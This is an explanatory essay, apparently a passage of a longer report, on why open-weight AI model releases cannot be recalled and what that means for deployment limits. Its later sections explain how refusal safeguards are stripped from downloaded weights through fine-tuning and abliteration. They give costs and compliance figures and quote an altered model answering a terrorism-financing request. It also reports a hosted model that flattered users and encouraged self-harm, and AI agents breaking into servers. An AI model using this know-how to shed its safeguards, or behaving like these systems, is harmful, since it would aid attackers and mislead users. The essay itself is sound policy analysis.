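# Why open-weight AI releases cannot be undone, and what that means for limits on deployment

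## What is handed over when model weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and share copies without the developer's help or knowledge. Most of the best-known AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, are instead hosted models, which run on machines the provider controls and which users can reach only through the provider's service.

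Many proposed rules for AI rely on a company standing between the model and its user, where it can check who the user is, see what the user asks for and refuse. Once the weights are published, people can run the model without going through the company, and the company cannot reverse this. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody can recall weights after release.

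### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model is a very long calculation. Software cuts the user's text into tokens (short words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation. The calculation produces a probability for every token that might come next, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Training starts with more or less random weights and gradually adjusts them, over an enormous amount of text, until the predictions are good. A capable model and a useless one of the same design differ almost entirely in their weights, and the code that runs the calculation is short by comparison.

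A developer who publishes a model's weights gives away the part that was expensive to produce. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, while copying the weights takes only bandwidth and disk space.

The downloader still needs serving software and hardware. Serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests, is easy to get. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that names SGLang and vLLM as the most popular tools. The hardware required depends heavily on the model's size. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits each. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on a Chinese technology site,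 gives these figures and concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards essentially cannot run the model. Kimi uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the storage by much, because different tokens use different weights.

That rules out most homes, but not a company, a university or anyone with the money to rent servers. Plenty of open-weight models are far smaller. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, so at four bits each it needs roughly 13.5 gigabytes, which a good gaming graphics card can hold. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes an even smaller model that East African farmers run on their phones, without a signal, to diagnose cassava disease.

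### Open-weight, open-source and hosted models

Developers can release a model to different degrees. They can keep it entirely to themselves, let people use it through an app, or offer an API, an interface through which customers' programs send requests. They may also let API customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. In all these cases the provider keeps the weights, even when a customer has changed them by fine-tuning. Once the weights can be downloaded, other people can hold them too. Among downloadable models, Bengio and colleagues distinguish those that also come with their training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

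The term "open source" properly belongs to that far end. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, expects enough information about the training data for others to build something similar. Mozilla checked sixteen notable "open" releases against the definition and found that none supplies this information. Licences often fall short too. Moonshot allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports two conditions. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display Kimi's name. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon's licence for its Ergo model grants similar freedoms, subject to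 an acceptable use policy.

The terms are still used loosely. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi as both open-weight and open source, which looks doubtful under the Initiative's definition. The label matters little for control, because missing training data makes a model harder to study and much harder to rebuild but doesn't stop anyone from running or changing it.

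### Who publishes weights

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models in late 2026, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen family. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) summarises the autumn report of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. The platform now holds over three million public models, including more than 170,000 that developers have built on Qwen. Each of these Qwen-based models is a separate set of files with its own history of changes.

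American companies have returned to releasing open-weight models after mostly staying away for a time. Amazon (2026) released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December, and names Meta's Muse Spark Open, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the French model Mistral Large 4 among its competitors. OpenAI has offered its gpt-oss open-weight models since August 2025. Some developers publish the weights of some models and withhold those of others. Alibaba, for example, publishes much of the Qwen family but offers its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, only as a hosted service.

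The leading open models are highly capable, though not quite the best. According to Hugging Face, they reach the same scores as closed models two to five months later, though the gap varies by test. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on a public coding benchmark but loses by 58.6 to 85.3 on software tasks that Amazon keeps private. The second result probably deserves more weight because private tasks are harder to train for, although Amazon chose the tasks and sells a rival to Kimi.

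### Why they do it

Privacy is the reason businesses give most readily for running a model on their own servers. A hospital or law firm that does this does not have to send patient notes or client files to anyone. A hosted service can promise something similar, but the customer has to trust the provider to keep that promise. Amazon, for example, says it stores no prompts or answers when customers use Ergo on its cloud.

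Downstream developers can also adapt a model by fine-tuning it for legal drafting, medical notes, or a language that no large company finds worth serving. Mozilla's example is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Neither this project nor the cassava app needs a model anywhere near the frontier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) opposes publishing the weights of the most capable systems but would still leave small educational models as open as possible. The general case for open weights does not establish that any particular large model should be released.

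Independent research is a better argument for openness near the frontier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outside researchers do safety work on a nearly state-of-the-art model. Security teams can also need open models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the company tried to investigate with hosted Claude models, but their safeguards blocked the reverse engineering because it looked like an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, as CBS News reports. This is only one case, and attackers get the same access to open models. Bengio and colleagues think wider scrutiny makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a model's flaws. They add that malicious users can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed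 ones.

Finally, publishing weights allows competition. Any company with the hardware can sell access to the same weights, subject to the licence, so no single seller controls the price. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had a list price of $4.40 per million tokens of output when Claude Fable 5 cost $50. Publication also affects who holds power over a technology that everyone comes to depend on, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats concentration of power as a real risk of keeping some models closed. More than 70 companies made the broader case for open weights in a letter to US policymakers in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it, saying that open weights may well make safeguards harder to develop.

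### What a provider can do while it hosts the model

A provider that hosts its model keeps a good deal of control after release, because it can choose who uses the model and monitor how they use it. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. After finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

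A provider that keeps the weights private can also reverse mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues cite this as the kind of fix that a developer cannot impose on every user once the weights are published. The table lists the provider's main powers and what happens to each after publication.

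| Power | While the provider hosts the model | For a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting users | The provider can require an account, an identity check or membership of a vetted group | Anyone with the files and the hardware can run it |
| Watching use | Every request passes through the provider's machines | Requests need never reach the developer |
| Limiting rates | The provider caps how much each account can do | The holder's hardware and budget are the only cap |
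| Changing safeguards | A new filter or version applies to every user at once | The holder can ignore the update or strip the safeguard out |
| Cutting off a user | The provider closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Shutting the model down | The provider stops serving it | Existing copies go on working |

Strictly speaking, most of these powers pass to whoever runs the model. If a firm downloads Kimi and sells access to it, that firm can check its customers, watch them and cut them off, as Moonshot can with its own customers. But Moonshot no longer has any technical means of making the firm do so. A person who runs the model privately holds all of these powers, but only over their own use.

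The same model can be offered both as a hosted service and as published weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model as a hosted service and promised the weights by 4 November. The service opened on 23 October, according to Metro Libre, and the weights followed on the promised day. For twelve days, Moonshot could have changed or withdrawn the model for everyone. Since then, it has been able to do so only for people who choose to use its own service.

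### Three kinds of limit, and where each one acts

A training limit is a rule on which training runs may go ahead, or how large they may be. It applies at the data centre, before there are any weights to publish, and binds the developer and whoever operates the chips. Computing power is the usual measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Crossing that threshold triggers duties but does not forbid the run, though a cap could use the same measure. Toh and Jain warn that the measure is coarse and that its relationship to capability changes as algorithms become more efficient.

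A deployment limit is a rule on who may use a trained model, for what, or at what scale. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos 5.2 is an example. Providers normally enforce these limits on their own servers, through the account system and the filters on requests and answers, so the limits depend directly on the powers listed in the table.

An autonomy limit is a rule on what an AI agent may do without human approval. An agent is a model inside a program, the agent software, that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Toh and Jain propose a scale that shows what such a rule might regulate:

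- Level 0: the system only answers direct prompts.
- Level 1: it uses tools within a single turn, and a person confirms.
- Level 2: it carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints.
- Level 3: it works for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions.
- Level 4: it can acquire resources, start further agents or change how it is itself deployed.

An autonomy limit would keep an agent at or below a set level of autonomy. The agent software enforces it, often with a sandbox (a closed environment that restricts what the agent can access) and a person who approves each risky step. Bengio and colleagues caution that human approval is often impractical when decisions come quickly, and that people tend to trust the system too much.

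Agent software often runs on the user's computer even when the model is hosted, but each step still requires a call to the provider, who can see the call and refuse to answer. With downloaded weights, the user controls both the software and the model and can combine them freely. Ergo, for example, works with coding agents from Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon advertises that Ergo sorted a weekend's customer support email from a single prompt, with no further human input.

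Pacing means slowing AI progress, or the use of AI, so that safety work can keep up. A pacing plan can restrain training, deployment, the autonomy of agents, or some mix of these. A plan that restrains deployment alone works only if every sufficiently capable model stays on machines whose operators will apply the restraint. If even one developer publishes comparable weights, that condition fails, at least for users who can afford the hardware.

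## Why published copies cannot be recalled

OpenAI published the 117 billion weights of its language model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the files total 60.8 gibibytes, or about 65 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in roughly nine minutes, and they can fit on a memory stick. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that it cannot add safeguards or "revoke access" after release.

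### From one upload to many copies

Anyone can download the first copies from Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues, writing mostly in 2025, reported over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b. That overstates the number of separate copies, because one company's servers may download the same files many times and many people delete them after a day. Still, if only one download in a thousand left a lasting copy, there would be over 3,000 new copies every month.

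Other channels then offer the model too. For example, LM Studio, a program that runs models on a personal computer, has a *gpt-oss-120b* page in its catalogue. OpenAI allowed this when it chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone pass copies on.

Users also convert the weights, because serving programs use different file formats. One user's page on Hugging Face offers gpt-oss-120b in a format for Apple's MLX software. The user made this copy from LM Studio's conversion of OpenAI's upload, so it could have appeared even if OpenAI's page had already been taken down. Conversion also changes the files, so a search for exact duplicates of the original would miss the converted copy. This copy is easy to find because the user labelled it honestly, but other users might not do the same.

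Finally, developers fine-tune the model and publish what they get. Most of these derivatives go on working whatever happens to the original model.

If the developer deletes the original upload, newcomers lose the best-known source. If the big platforms also remove the mirrors and conversions they can find, the model becomes noticeably harder to get. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, think this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but add that motivated people can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) likewise says that developers and platforms together can stop further distribution through their own channels but can't revoke the copies people already have.

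Corrections also reach those copies only if the people who hold the copies want the corrections. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The concession is notable because Z.AI, which develops the GLM open-weight models, co-wrote the framework.

### How thorough a takedown would have to be

Suppose there are 10,000 copies of a model, and an extraordinarily good takedown campaign removes each one with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that all of them vanish is

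0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 22,000. On average ten copies survive. To have even a 50% chance of removing everything, the campaign could miss no more than about one copy in 14,000. And one survivor is enough, because its owner can upload it again.

Removals on the internet are not independent. A platform can delete thousands of copies with one decision, so removals on the same platform tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of removing all the *public* copies is higher than the formula suggests. But private copies reduce the overall chance by much more. If a single copy sits on a disk that nobody knows about, the probability of removing it is close to zero, and so is the probability of removing every copy. Assuming a 0.999 probability of removal for each copy is therefore very generous.

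On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March, someone uploaded the weights as a torrent and shared the link on the 4chan message board. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the files to each other, so there is no central server to switch off. By 4 March, copies were on Hugging Face. Meta asked Hugging Face to remove them on 6 March, and it did. On 20 March, Meta filed a copyright complaint with GitHub about a script that fetched the weights from a mirror, and GitHub removed the script the next day.

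Both platforms cooperated quickly, but two weeks after its first takedown request Meta was still dealing with new routes to the same files. That July, it dropped the restriction for the next generation and published Llama 2 for anyone to download, with permission for many commercial uses. Meta's position in March was better than that of a developer who publishes on purpose, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, because Meta could call the copies unauthorised.

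### Two withdrawals of hosted models

In April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling back a flattering GPT-4o update about five days after the rollout began. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version reached users on 24 and 25 April, and that by Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

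OpenAI had tested this update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version early liked it. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. Ordinary use exposed the fault within days. This is only one case, and fairly mild compared with the dangers people worry about in biology or hacking, but it illustrates why reversal matters, since a developer can't count on finding every problem before release.

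The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 was larger and more contentious. Anthropic released both on 9 June, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive requiring a licence to export the models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. It responded to the directive by disabling both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed the directive to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

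Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the reason was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic thought this was a poor reason for a recall. It tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. One of them was Kimi K2.7, an older model from Moonshot, which a directive to Anthropic did not restrict. The comparison deserves some caution because it comes from the company whose product was off the market, although Anthropic says US government testers also judged its safeguards to be very strong.

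On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies, which Fortune (2026) puts at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about nineteen days after the shutdown. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It applied to every Fable 5 user at once, and it also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding.

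The directive is instructive even if it was a mistake. A single letter to one company stopped a model worldwide on the day it arrived, and the government could undo the decision when it changed its mind. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same letter could have stopped its service and any further uploads it made, but not the copies that people had made in the three days before the letter arrived.

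Withdrawal has limits even for a hosted model. It doesn't take back code that users have already generated or advice they have already followed, and it depends on the provider keeping the weights secret, which Meta's experience shows is not guaranteed. Withdrawal can also hurt customers, as when those who had built on Fable 5 lost it without warning because of a dispute they had no part in. A company running gpt-oss-120b on its own machines can't lose its model that way, which for some businesses is a good reason to prefer open weights.

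### What it is worth to wait

A developer who isn't sure about a model can host it first and publish it later, but can't go back to hosted-only access after publishing it. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" for this reason.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared malicious uses such as spam and fake reviews. It released a small version first, then one with 774 million weights in August, and the full model on 5 November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not recall a version once it had published it, but until November it could still decide not to publish the largest. Critics thought OpenAI was too cautious. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared.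 In hindsight she seems to have been right about GPT-2, but that doesn't settle whether waiting was a bad decision given what people knew in February 2019.

A small model makes the trade-off clearer. There are two periods, and four quantities:

- *b* is the benefit, in each period, of having the weights public.
- *h* is the benefit, in one period, of offering the model only as a hosted service. It is smaller than *b*, because hosting rules out private use and some research.
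- *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous.
- *H* is the total harm if the weights are public and the model is dangerous.

Publishing now brings the benefit *b* in both periods but risks the harm *H* with probability *p*, so it is worth 2*b* − *pH*. Hosting first brings *h* in the first period. The developer then publishes the model if it proves safe, gaining *b* in the second period, or shuts it down if it proves dangerous, gaining nothing more. Hosting first is therefore worth *h* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

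Waiting is better when *h* + (1 − *p*)*b* > 2*b* − *pH*, which rearranges to

*p*(*H* − *b*) > *b* − *h*.

The right-hand side is the loss from waiting, which is the difference in benefit between open and hosted use over one period. The left-hand side is the average gain from waiting, since with probability *p* the developer avoids the harm *H* but gives up the second-period benefit *b*. With *b* = 10, *h* = 7 and *H* = 500, the values are as follows.

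| Probability that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Host first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5 | 16.5 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 16.8 |
| 0.005 | 17.5 | 16.95 |

The two choices are worth the same at *p* = 3/490, or about 0.006. At *p* = 0.02, publishing now is worth 10 and hosting first is worth 16.8. A developer who asked only whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harms would publish now. A release can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and still be premature, because the test leaves out the value of being able to decide later with more information.

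None of these numbers is a measurement. *H* is the least well known, and the answer depends heavily on it. If *H* is 50 instead of 500, publishing now is better as long as *p* is below 7.5%. For a small model that diagnoses plant disease, *H* is presumably tiny, so waiting would be pointless.

The calculation also assumes that hosting a dangerous model always reveals the danger, which it won't in practice. Suppose hosting reveals the danger only with probability *d*, and otherwise the developer publishes the model in the second period and the full harm follows. Waiting is then better if *pd*(*H* − *b*) > *b* − *h*. At *p* = 0.02, waiting is still better as long as *d* is above about 0.31, so with these numbers hosting doesn't need to be a very reliable test.

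Widespread ordinary use can reveal faults like GPT-4o's flattery, but a provider could host a model for a year without learning what harm someone could do by retraining its weights. Deliberate tests can help assess that risk. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of it for harmful biology and hacking, and concluded that this version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability in both.

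The calculation also assumes that hosting does no harm in the meantime. A hosted model can help an attacker who gets past its filters, and that harm should be subtracted. At *p* = 0.02 and with perfect detection, though, publishing now would be the better choice only if a dangerous model did more than 340 in harm while hosted, which is most of the 500 it does when public.

The developer must also be really free to decide against publishing in the second period. Moonshot had already promised a publication date for Kimi K3.1 Pro when it began hosting the model. It could have broken that promise if it had found something alarming, but a company that has already announced it will publish gains less from waiting than the formula implies.

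The last assumption is that nobody else publishes an equivalent model first. By August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2, other developers had used its published methods to build a replica, OpenGPT-2, for about $50,000 in computing costs. When another developer's model already provides the same dangerous help, withholding one's own prevents much less harm, and *H* should include only the harm that one's own release adds. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss-120b because, on most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the version that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but a series of releases can add a great deal of harm even if each adds little, and nobody can take back any of them.

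Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set the capability levels that trigger concern lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The reason is that only a hosted model's provider has a second chance to catch what the first evaluation missed.

### Do old models stop mattering?

A natural objection is that irreversibility matters less than it seems because AI models soon become outdated. On this view, nobody needs to recall the first LLaMA today, because better models are free and anyone who wants to write spam will use one of them.

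Many harms from an open-weight model depend on an advantage over someone else, and that advantage fades as newer models spread. A model that writes spam too convincing for filters to detect is a problem until the filters improve. Much of hacking is similar. If defenders have newer models than attackers, they can find and fix the flaws that an old model would have found, at least in software that its owners keep up to date.

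Other dangers don't depend on who has the best model. Suppose a model can guide a person with modest training through the steps of making a dangerous pathogen. A better model doesn't make the biology harder, so the instructions would work as well in ten years as on the day of release, even if the model were obsolete by then. We can learn little about this case from GPT-2 and LLaMA, since neither had such a capability.

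Changes in the world around the model can reduce an absolute danger. Tse and colleagues include "societal resilience" among the factors that determine a model's risk, and better vaccines or stricter checks on orders of synthetic DNA would make the same weights less dangerous. But time alone doesn't reduce the danger, because people have to build those defences, and that may take longer than the open release did.

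An old model can become more dangerous over time. When GPT-2 was new, its full version could take several minutes to make a single prediction on an ordinary processor, but computers now run far larger models comfortably. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for almost any home machine today, but that protection weakens as memory gets cheaper. People can also fine-tune an old model on newer data or connect it to better agent software, so its abilities on release day are roughly a minimum.

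People also do not necessarily abandon a model quickly. A mirror site's March 2026 copy of OpenAI's Hugging Face page shows 4.6 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b in the previous month, more than Casper and colleagues reported. This figure is second-hand, and downloads are a rough measure of use. But the count showed no sign of people losing interest seven months after release, even though several stronger open models were available.

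## How built-in restrictions are removed

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent usually relies on several safeguards. The provider runs some of them as separate programs around the model, and the developer has trained others into the weights. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the separate programs. They can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, or edit the weights directly to remove its refusals, a technique called abliteration.

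### Filters stay behind

A hosted model often runs with two filters, one for requests and one for answers. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly combine such filters with a model trained to refuse, so if a request gets past one layer, another may still stop it.

The filters are separate software, so downloading the main model's weights doesn't download them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, and a company building a homework helper may want to use it, but the model runs without one, so anyone who wants unfiltered answers can leave it out. The weights don't include the provider's system prompt either, and whoever runs the model writes their own.

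Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and the effects of that training remain in the weights they release. This works tolerably well as long as nobody tampers with the model. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, scores models out of 100 on how consistently they refuse requests a terrorist might make. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 97, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. An abliterated version, modified to suppress refusals, scored about 3.

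### Why refusal training is shallow

A language model learns most of what it knows about chemistry and programming during its main training run, from an enormous amount of text. Refusal training comes later and is small by comparison. Most of the evidence suggests that it teaches the model not to use dangerous knowledge rather than erasing that knowledge.

An early version of this idea comes from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which used very small models and artificial tasks so that the researchers could inspect what changed inside. In one experiment, a model that had mostly learned to count the letter *a* in a string was then trained to count the letter *b*. The new examples always had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding one. After this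 training it seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*s, but much of that ability came back when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 of its neurons (small units of the calculation). They called the part added by the further training a "wrapper" around a capability that was still there.

The researchers also trained small models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories had a twist. Thirty steps of retraining raised that to 56%. A comparison model that had never seen a twist in its original training also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after thirty steps and 44% after three hundred. The first model changed faster because it was recovering an ability it already had.

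*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training in the chat models it studied mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. That can be enough, because a model chooses each token based on the ones before it, and an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. When the researchers made a model without safety training favour refusal openings, it became about as safe on their tests as a model that had been through the training. But if anything leads a safety-trained model to open differently, it may give the answer it would have given without the training.

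Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing takes few examples, because they only have to teach it to answer where it would have declined. They don't have to teach it the subject itself, such as chemistry. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer may also strip out a safety wrapper by accident while fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task.

### Refusal as a direction inside the model

Abliteration grew out of research on where in a model's calculation a refusal arises. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular pattern of change in the numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the lists that chat models produce for harmful and harmless instructions, and took the average difference as a "refusal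 direction".

They then removed the part of each list that lay along this direction, much as one might erase how far north a ship is but keep how far east. The models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. Abliteration builds a change similar to the removal into the weights, so the altered model largely stops refusing harmful requests for everyone who runs it, and it can be copied like any other file.

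Later work has complicated this account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, but all seemed to share a common core. *Minionese* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. An altered model may therefore still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. This would fit the abliterated Llama model's reply to a question about setting up a fake charity for terrorists, which began "A clever and concerning plan!" and then listed twenty tactics.

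Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one study that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads (the components that relate tokens to one another) and another that attributed over 90% of the effect to as few as 5% of neurons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against generalising from such results. They come from particular models and attack methods, and don't show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

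The edit can also weaken the model or leave some refusals in place. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, notes that altered models can perform measurably worse than the originals. He adds that the outcome is less certain for the largest models, though researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Two altered models in his own tests complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. A broader survey by Sokhansanj (2025), cited in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found that such models comply with 74% of unsafe requests on average, so many still refuse a fair amount.

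### What removal costs

In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B so that it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. According to Hadley, they used a single graphics card and spent less than $200. That was already trivial compared with the cost of training the model, but the work required expertise.

By 2026, removing the restrictions took much less skill. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, in The Irish Times, describes tests that the Financial Times and the AI safety company Alice ran in May on models with their safeguards removed. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, and the altered model answered questions about toxins that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 produced code for stealing credit card details.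 Google replied that abliteration is a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its models for safety before release.

The researchers used fine-tuning in 2023 and the newspaper used a program that automates abliteration, so the two results aren't a like-for-like measure of falling costs. The more important change is probably that more people can now remove the restrictions. According to 10a Labs, a security research company, this kind of work required a good understanding of a model's internals until free software automated it in November 2025. People published about 89 new altered models a month on Hugging Face before then and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after, not counting repackaged copies.

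Most people couldn't load a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, let alone remove its restrictions in ten minutes on ordinary hardware. But only one person with a suitable server has to remove them, and everyone else can download the result. Tech Against Terrorism found that altered versions of popular open-weight models appear within three days of release, and that an altered version of one Alibaba model appeared within a day.

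### How many altered models there are

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. By October 2026, a search for "abliterated" returned more than 8,000, CBS News reports. This is less than 0.3% of the three million public models on the platform.

Other counts differ because they cover different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, looked for models whose refusals had been removed by any method. 10a Labs separated the original altered models from copies that other users had compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers.

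| Date | Count on Hugging Face | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Abliterated models | WXXI News |
| 2025 | 11,598 | Uncensored models, by any method | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
| January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | Uncensored models, by any method | 10a Labs |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models | WXXI News |
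| October 2026 | Over 8,000 | Search results for "abliterated" | CBS News |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 29,000 | Repositories that advertise models as uncensored or without safeguards | CBS News |

Only the table's counts of abliterated models are roughly comparable with each other, so the table is not a single series that falls and then rises. These counts probably include many repackaged copies, since 10a Labs found 2.4 copies for every original. It also used an AI model to sort the repositories and did not check the results against human judgement.

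Download figures are even harder to interpret. The developer of the automated software told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. Both figures are his own claims, and the first probably includes repackaged copies, because 10a Labs found only about 1,500 new originals, made by any method, in the software's first four and a half months. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, but the tenth most popular had over 2.5 million, so a typical model presumably had far fewer than the average.

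Downloading a model that doesn't refuse is not in itself a harmful use, and many people have ordinary reasons to want one. Refusal training often blocks harmless requests. Security researchers need to study attacks, and police may want to simulate them. Some people want pornography. Others, including the developer of the automated software, object on principle to a few companies deciding what an AI model may discuss. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face similarly says that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful".

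The best evidence about purpose comes from software built on these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such programs on GitHub and classified 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classified the rest as ambiguous. Together the programs had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, an average of roughly seven each, so most probably have few users.

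Direct evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended the automated software to another. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no terrorists or extremist groups using the models it tested. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model running on someone's own computer may leave no record that outsiders can see.

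### Removing a refusal and adding a skill

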